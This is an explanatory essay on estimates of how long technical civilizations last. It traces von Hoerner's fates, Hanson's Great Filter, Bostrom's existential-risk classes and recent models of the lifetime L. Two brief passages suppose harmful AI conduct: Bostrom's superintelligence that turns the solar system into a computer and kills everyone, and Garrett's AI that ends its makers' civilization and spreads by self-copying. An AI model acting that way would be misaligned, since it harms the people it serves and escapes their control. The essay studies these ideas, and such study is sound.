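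Von Hoerner's argument is partly sound, since mutation does make a harmful gene more common when medicine weakens selection against it. But he was wrong to think hereditary disease would spread even without new mutations. More people would be living with a disease once it stopped killing them, but without mutation the share of babies born with it would stay the same. Each child carries some sixty or seventy new mutations, most of which have no noticeable effect. Selection also continues, since many embryos with serious defects miscarry and people still differ in how many children they have.

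How quickly a genetic disease becomes more common after a cure depends on how it is inherited. Some diseases develop only in children who inherit a faulty gene from both parents. If such a disease used to kill one child in 100,000, with new mutations just replacing the copies lost, it would take about 130 generations to become twice as common after a complete cure, assuming patients then had as many children as anyone else. That is more than 3,000 years, so von Hoerner's "some thousand years" was reasonable for this type. A fatal disease caused by only one faulty copy would become twice as common within a single generation of a cure, though from a very low level.

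The need for breeding does not follow. Parents can already learn whether they carry a faulty gene and have embryos tested, and doctors have begun to treat some inherited diseases by editing the patient's cells. None of this requires anyone to decide who should have children. Von Hoerner knew that making that decision was the worst part of his proposal. He asked who would choose the human types that were "not to be continued" and called it a terrible thought, but he still wrote that some day we must do it. Several countries had tried this in the twentieth century, and their officials sterilized large numbers of people against their will on the basis of very poor science. The harm builds up over thousands of years and people can reduce it by their own choices, so it cannot justify giving any government that power again.

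### Survival through stagnation

In the 1961 table every civilization came to an end. By 1975 von Hoerner thought that most planets would finally hold one that lasts. A civilization that fails in a crisis leaves room for another try, by the same species if the damage is limited or by a different one much later. A civilization that succeeds stays. He called this "repeated filtering", and the logic is simple enough to put into numbers. On the 1961 figures 35 per cent of civilizations avoid destroying themselves and a planet gets four attempts, so the chance that all four fail is 0.65 multiplied by itself four times, or 18 per cent. Even at those odds 82 per cent of planets would have produced a civilization that got past the danger of war. (Robin Hanson's later Great Filter works the other way round, as whatever stops planets from producing lasting, expanding life.)

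So von Hoerner had filled in the empty row himself, far more generously than Sagan had. That made the absence of any observed sign of other civilizations, now often called the Great Silence, much harder to explain, because if nearly every habitable planet has an old and capable society, the work of at least one should be visible.

Von Hoerner's answer was stagnation, a stable condition in which a society survives by giving up change and large projects. He argued that competition drives development but is deadly between nations with nuclear weapons. Survivors would need a strong world government and would come to distrust anything new, because any change might be fatal. George Orwell's *1984* described how terror could hold such a society still, but von Hoerner thought the method in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* had better prospects. A society that had to breed its members selectively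 anyway might as well breed contented ones, and then nobody would want to change anything. He warned that he was arguing in "statements, overstatements, and slogans" and hoped he was wrong. But he would not count on such a society dying of boredom, since ants had not changed for a long time either and still survived.

On this view, a society can last far longer than L, the time it remains detectable in the Drake equation. A stagnant society may survive for millions of years after it stops sending signals or building anything a distant astronomer would notice. In 1973, von Hoerner felt that stagnation works together with a change of interest, the last of the fates he listed in 1961.

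The weak step in the argument is the inference that a society that survives will become unable to start anything. A society can control its weapons without suppressing curiosity in general, and the population crisis turned out not to require a world government. The claim that stagnation could be irreversible depends on selective breeding, which in turn depends on the weakest part of the genetic argument.

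### Between catastrophe and stagnation

Von Hoerner hoped for a "narrow path" between the two dangers, and thought that interstellar communication might provide it. Contact would bring rivals and new ideas without the risk of war, since civilizations so far apart can outdo but not kill each other. But contact takes a long time. If one star in ten at some time has a civilization that tries to make contact, each attempt must last at least 2,000 years for two of them to overlap long enough for a signal and a reply. If only one star in a thousand does, the minimum is about 6,000 years, the figure he had reached in 1973. A hundredfold change in the number of civilizations changes the minimum only about threefold, because the minimum depends on the fourth root of that number.

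A society therefore has to be restless enough to start a project and steady enough to continue it for thousands of years. Von Hoerner saw the same tension in the searches of his own day. He told Gearhart in 1979 that a fully international effort might well end the search for signals because it would consist of committees, and that nobody would have reached the Moon without the Cold War.

Von Hoerner also changed his mind about interstellar travel. In 1962 he had ruled it out because he calculated that a fast ship would need a power plant that could supply a small city but weighed no more than 33 grams. By 1975 he conceded that this was wrong, since the physicist Freeman Dyson had shown that a ship could reach a thirtieth of the speed of light by exploding hydrogen bombs behind it. He still thought such voyages extremely unlikely. In 1979, however, he described to Gearhart how families living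 in "mobile homes" could cross the Galaxy over many generations with little more than existing technology, settling planet after planet as the Polynesians had settled the Pacific. He reckoned that such a wave of settlement could have started from any of a billion planets some 4 billion years ago. It should then have reached the Earth long before humans appeared, but it had not.

This would require every surviving civilization to stagnate. He said that survival might require stagnation, but he doubted that such a rule could hold "without an exception or two in a billion of cases". If one survivor in a million stayed curious, a billion planets would yield a thousand such civilizations, and a single one could settle the Galaxy. Lem had made much the same objection to the 1961 table, in which no civilization could escape.

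## The Great Filter, existential risk and new estimates of L, 1998 to 2026

In 1998 the American economist Robin Hanson built a general argument on the problem that had troubled von Hoerner in 1979, the absence of settlers from any older civilization. Hanson argued that something must make it very unlikely that dead matter leads to lasting, expanding life, and he called this the Great Filter. Because some of the filter may still lie ahead of us, he treated the Great Silence as evidence about human extinction.

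### Hanson's argument

Hanson began by observing that species and societies on Earth tend to fill every place they can live in, and that a few willing individuals are enough to start. He thought that travel between the stars might become possible within a few centuries, perhaps with tiny machines that copy themselves. Some of our descendants would then go, even if most preferred to stay home. Their colonies would found further colonies until they ran into another expanding civilization. They would also surround stars with solar collectors or take the stars apart for material, which astronomers would notice.

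Astronomers have seen no sign of a civilization expanding through space, and can explain the stars and galaxies they see by ordinary lifeless processes. Hanson concluded that no civilization had started such an expansion near enough and early enough to reach us. Because the visible universe has so many stars, the chance that a given star produces an expansion can't be much more than one in 10²².

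That chance is the product of the probabilities of several steps. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) lists Hanson's nine: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, intelligent animals with tools, a civilization like ours, and the expansion itself. Biologists, astronomers and social scientists can each make their own steps look fairly easy, but the product is then far too large, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. We are rare and lucky if we have already passed that step, but if it is still ahead of us, nearly every civilization at our stage fails.

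The easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects are. Hanson therefore thought that finding other life would usually be bad news. Microbes that had arisen independently on Mars would show that the early steps are easy, leaving more of the filter for later. He placed most of the filter in biology. In one version of his calculation, eleven steps each have a chance of about one in a hundred, giving a combined chance of one in 10²². The last step is our own survival, so even if the filter is spread evenly, humanity has only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

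Von Hoerner reasoned from guesses about our future to what a search would find, while Hanson started from the silence and worked back to our prospects. Hanson also needed the share of civilizations that ever begin to spread, whereas von Hoerner wanted L. Hanson cited a 1978 article by von Hoerner for the point that separate expansions would probably differ in culture and bodily form, but not the 1961 paper.

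### Why a short lifetime is not enough

Von Hoerner's 1961 figures imply that the Galaxy has produced about 30 billion technical civilizations over 5 billion years. If 65 per cent of them destroyed themselves, more than 10 billion escaped that fate, and even a rate of 99 per cent would leave 300 million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, accordingly wrote that a self-destruction rate of 99 per cent would do little to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. To keep the Galaxy unsettled, such fates would have to stop all but about one civilization in 30 billion.

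The average lifetime of civilizations, L, does not show whether any of them has spread through the galaxy. One civilization that lasted 5 billion years would add only two months to the average lifetime of 30 billion civilizations. L could therefore be 6,500 years even if a single long-lived civilization had filled the galaxy long ago.

None of von Hoerner's fates seems thorough enough to stop every civilization. The destruction of all life is final wherever it happens, but he gave it a probability of only 5 per cent. After the destruction of higher life, a new civilization could arise on the same planet, so the destruction would have to happen again each time. A long series of dangers could stop more civilizations. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) describes a society that must survive 70 independent crises with an even chance in each. Its chance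 of reaching the stars is below one in 10²¹, and 35 such crises would be enough to leave, on average, less than one survivor among von Hoerner's 30 billion civilizations. But the crises would probably not be independent. A society that has survived thirty of them is likely to be unusually careful, so its chances in the next should be better than even.

Degeneration is too slow to be a good filter. Von Hoerner allowed 30,000 years for it, long enough for a ship travelling at a thirtieth of the speed of light to cover 1,000 light years.

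Loss of interest easily explains a lack of radio signals, because a bored society stops transmitting, but it is much worse at explaining a lack of settlement. Everyone who could build a ship, and all their descendants, would have to lose interest in billions of separate civilizations. Hanson thought that even people absorbed in virtual worlds would want more matter and energy to run their computers. To stop them from spreading, a government would need worldwide control over child-bearing, economic growth and the spread of ideas. Such control is close to what von Hoerner called stagnation. A change of taste alone would therefore not be a filter, but one enforced everywhere before the first ship left might be.

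Hanson's argument assumes that expansion continues once it begins. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes models in which ships have a limited range or too few colonies send out others, leaving large regions empty. It also cites a proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that fast-growing civilizations collapse while sustainable ones spread slowly or not at all. If they are right, an unsettled Earth is weaker evidence of a Great Filter, and the fates would need to stop far fewer civilizations to explain it.

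Dougan proposes another late filter, falling birth rates. In his forecast women eventually have about 1.35 children each, which leaves some 10 million people around the year 2500 and fewer than 10,000 by 3000. This is the reverse of von Hoerner's population forecast, but it has the same fault of extending a trend for centuries without allowing people to respond. Falling birth rates would also fail as a filter if some groups kept having large families and their children did the same, since these groups would come to make up most of the population.

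### Fates and existential risks

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these risks into four classes. In a bang, a sudden disaster causes extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a civilization far beyond present human abilities. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives in a narrow and undesirable form. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually loses almost everything we value.

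| Von Hoerner's fate | Closest class | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life | Bang | Little |
| Destruction of higher life only | Bang | Von Hoerner allowed for another species to try again |
| Physical or mental degeneration | Crunch | Bostrom thought genetic decline too slow to matter |
| Loss of interest | Crunch, if permanent | A society that can change its mind keeps its potential |
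| Stagnation (added in the 1970s) | Crunch or shriek | It is a shriek if posthumanity comes first |

Von Hoerner's and Bostrom's lists overlap a good deal, and both men used *Brave New World* to illustrate a society that has stopped developing. These similarities are not evidence that Bostrom borrowed from von Hoerner. Bostrom cites Hanson but not von Hoerner.

Some existential disasters would not help to explain the silence. In one of Bostrom's bangs, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a computer and kills everyone. A distant astronomer would find the solar system easier to notice than before. Whimpers may be just as visible, since one of Bostrom's examples is a race to settle space in which the winners spend everything on further settlement. The chance that humanity comes to a bad end therefore differs from the chance that its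 region of space stays quiet.

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the risk. The direct way is to list the possible failures, give each a probability, and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. Von Hoerner's 1961 table lists failures and their probabilities, but these add up to one, which leaves no chance of success. The indirect way uses general evidence such as the Great Silence. Bostrom thought we could learn little about our future from this evidence, because several steps in evolution could be hard enough to explain it. Taking everything together, he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

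### From guessed weights to models

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos cited von Hoerner's 1961 paper directly and replaced the list of fates with two numbers. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Civilization then survives for y years with probability

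C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and L is less than 1/(E × P). Von Hoerner's formula for the risk of nuclear war has the same form, with changes of weapons in place of dangerous individuals.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos put E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biotechnology could make E far larger. He counted about 180,000 people who had each published at least five articles involving genetic techniques over eight years. For civilization to last 6,500 years on average with that many people able to end it, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to be less than one in a billion. Sotos also calculated that if a million people each had a yearly chance of one in a billion, half of all civilizations would end within 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would remain after 56,000 years.

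Sotos offered this as a possible Great Filter, but the model works only if civilizations develop starflight very late. With his figures, about 60 per cent of civilizations survive 500 years, by which time some might already be leaving their planets. Reducing von Hoerner's 30 billion to one would take 24,000 years. The result also depends on every civilization facing the same risk. If one in a million reduced its risk a thousandfold, nearly all of them would still exist after 56,000 years. Sotos recognized that defences against engineered diseases could lower E, but he expected them to lag behind the weapons.

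Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, avoided guessing at causes altogether. These two physicists in Tehran asked how long civilizations can last if we are the only one in the Galaxy now. They used much the same formula as von Hoerner in 1973, with an extra factor, f, for the share of Earth-like planets that ever produce a technical civilization. With a million planets that each support life for 5 billion years, and f equal to 1,

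N = 1,000,000 × 1 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000

so N stays at or below one only if L is no more than 5,000 years.

This limit depends almost entirely on the assumptions, so its closeness to von Hoerner's 6,500 years does little to support his estimate. Setting f to 1 assumes that life, intelligence and technology arise on every Earth-like planet. If they arise on one in a hundred, the limit rises to 500,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani also put the number of planets between 100,000 and 10 million, and that range alone gives limits from 50,000 years down to 500. With von Hoerner's 1961 inputs, the same rule would limit L to two months.

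The absence of contact does not show that N is one. Two civilizations on opposite sides of the Galaxy could easily miss each other, and astronomers have searched only a small part of it with any sensitivity. Rahvar and Rouhani granted that lifetimes of up to about 100,000 years would still fit the lack of contact, and they called their result a constraint and not a prediction.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, questioned whether a civilization has a single lifetime at all. They simulated ten possible futures for the Earth over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. A civilization uses up its resources year by year, and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades, recovers part of its resources and starts again. The share of time it spends active replaces continuous survival, giving

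effective L = active share × length of the period

In the worst scenario, "Living with the Land", the initial resources last about 240 years. After each collapse, the civilization is dormant for about a century, then recovers a tenth of the resources, which last another 24 years. It is active for 38 per cent of the time. Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run, while two never collapsed because their settings ruled it out. How fast a society used its resources and what fraction it recovered usually mattered most. Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit stories about the future, so the results show how the model behaves, not how likely any of the futures is.

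They suggested that such interruptions might help to explain the silence, but the effect is small. Over a much longer period, the active share in the worst scenario would fall towards 24 years in every 124, or 19 per cent. That would cut the number of detectable civilizations to a fifth and increase the distance between them by about 70 per cent. Some traces of a civilization would outlast its collapse. Tetrafluoromethane, an industrial gas, stays in the air for about 50,000 years, longer than any lifetime in von Hoerner's table. If astronomers learn to detect it on distant planets, L will depend partly on how long such gases last.

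In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that artificial intelligence ends civilizations before they can settle other planets. He put L at 100 to 200 years, which with his rate of one new civilization per century leaves one or two in the Galaxy. But the machines might survive their makers. Garrett wrote that they would be especially well suited to space travel, and he took the absence of such machines as further evidence for a filter. For AI to be that filter, it must almost always destroy itself as well. Dougan answers that machines will never become conscious and will stop working once their makers are gone, but a machine may not need consciousness to build copies of itself.

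### The case that life is rare

Sandberg and colleagues argued that short lifetimes aren't needed to explain the silence. In their view, people expect a crowded galaxy because they use a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation and forget how uncertain those guesses are.

They illustrated this with nine imaginary factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average of each is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one civilization for every billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, which makes an empty galaxy seem practically impossible. But when the nine factors are drawn at random many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of the draws, because some draws contain several very small numbers, even though the average number of civilizations is still 100.

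For the Drake equation itself, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" let L range from 100 years to 10 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. It allowed far more uncertainty about the origin of life, whose rate it spread over many tens of powers of ten. The average N was 27 million, yet there was a 52 per cent chance that N was below one.

Sandberg and colleagues then took the silence into account. This reduced their middle estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence used. Their middle estimate for L began at a million years and never fell below 450,000. L changed less because, when a product turns out smaller than expected, the estimate of its least certain factor falls most. They concluded that the silence is only very weak evidence about how soon we will go extinct.

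This is a strong objection to inferring a short L from observations of the sky, but it is less effective against Hanson's argument. Sandberg and colleagues' largest reduction comes from the absence of settlers, and their main formula for it uses N/L, the birth rate of civilizations, so L drops out. The formula assumes that civilizations settle the Galaxy once they arise. If nearly all of them fail to do so, the birth rate could be high without any settlers reaching us. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion could change if the share of civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about life to less than seven powers of ten.

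In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, the philosopher James Fodor objected that the result depends on an enormous range, chosen with little justification, for the fraction of habitable planets where life arises. He preferred a range of 1 to 100 per cent, partly because life appeared so early on Earth. With this and some smaller changes, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy fell to 6 per cent.

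Life's early start is weaker evidence than it seems. Hanson gave the example of someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, the three hardest of which would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases when all five open in time, each of those three takes between 12 and 15 minutes on average, however hard it is. Similarly, we could only be here if every step leading to us had finished in time, so a fairly quick origin of life doesn't show that this step was easy. Fodor's criticism of the range still stands, because nobody knows whether the uncertainty about life covers two powers of ten or two hundred.

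Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later helped to show that a different assumption makes the outlook worse. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), Olson and Ord considered q, the share of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand across the universe. They used the Self-Indication Assumption, a rule for reasoning as if one were a random draw from all possible observers. It favours universes with many civilizations in our position. When q is low, such civilizations can be common and still find empty space around them, so applying the rule means dividing the probability of each value of q by q. Someone who first thought 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely would then favour 0.1 per cent by a hundred to one.

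That is a very large change to base on a disputed rule. The rule gives almost no weight to the possibility that the universe is small, and many people regard this as a reason to reject the rule. The calculation also starts from great uncertainty about how often civilizations arise. Because q covers every reason for failing to expand, including a decision to give up technology, even a very low value would not mean that civilizations die young. Olson and Ord noted that the estimate should rise again if humanity develops the means to spread.
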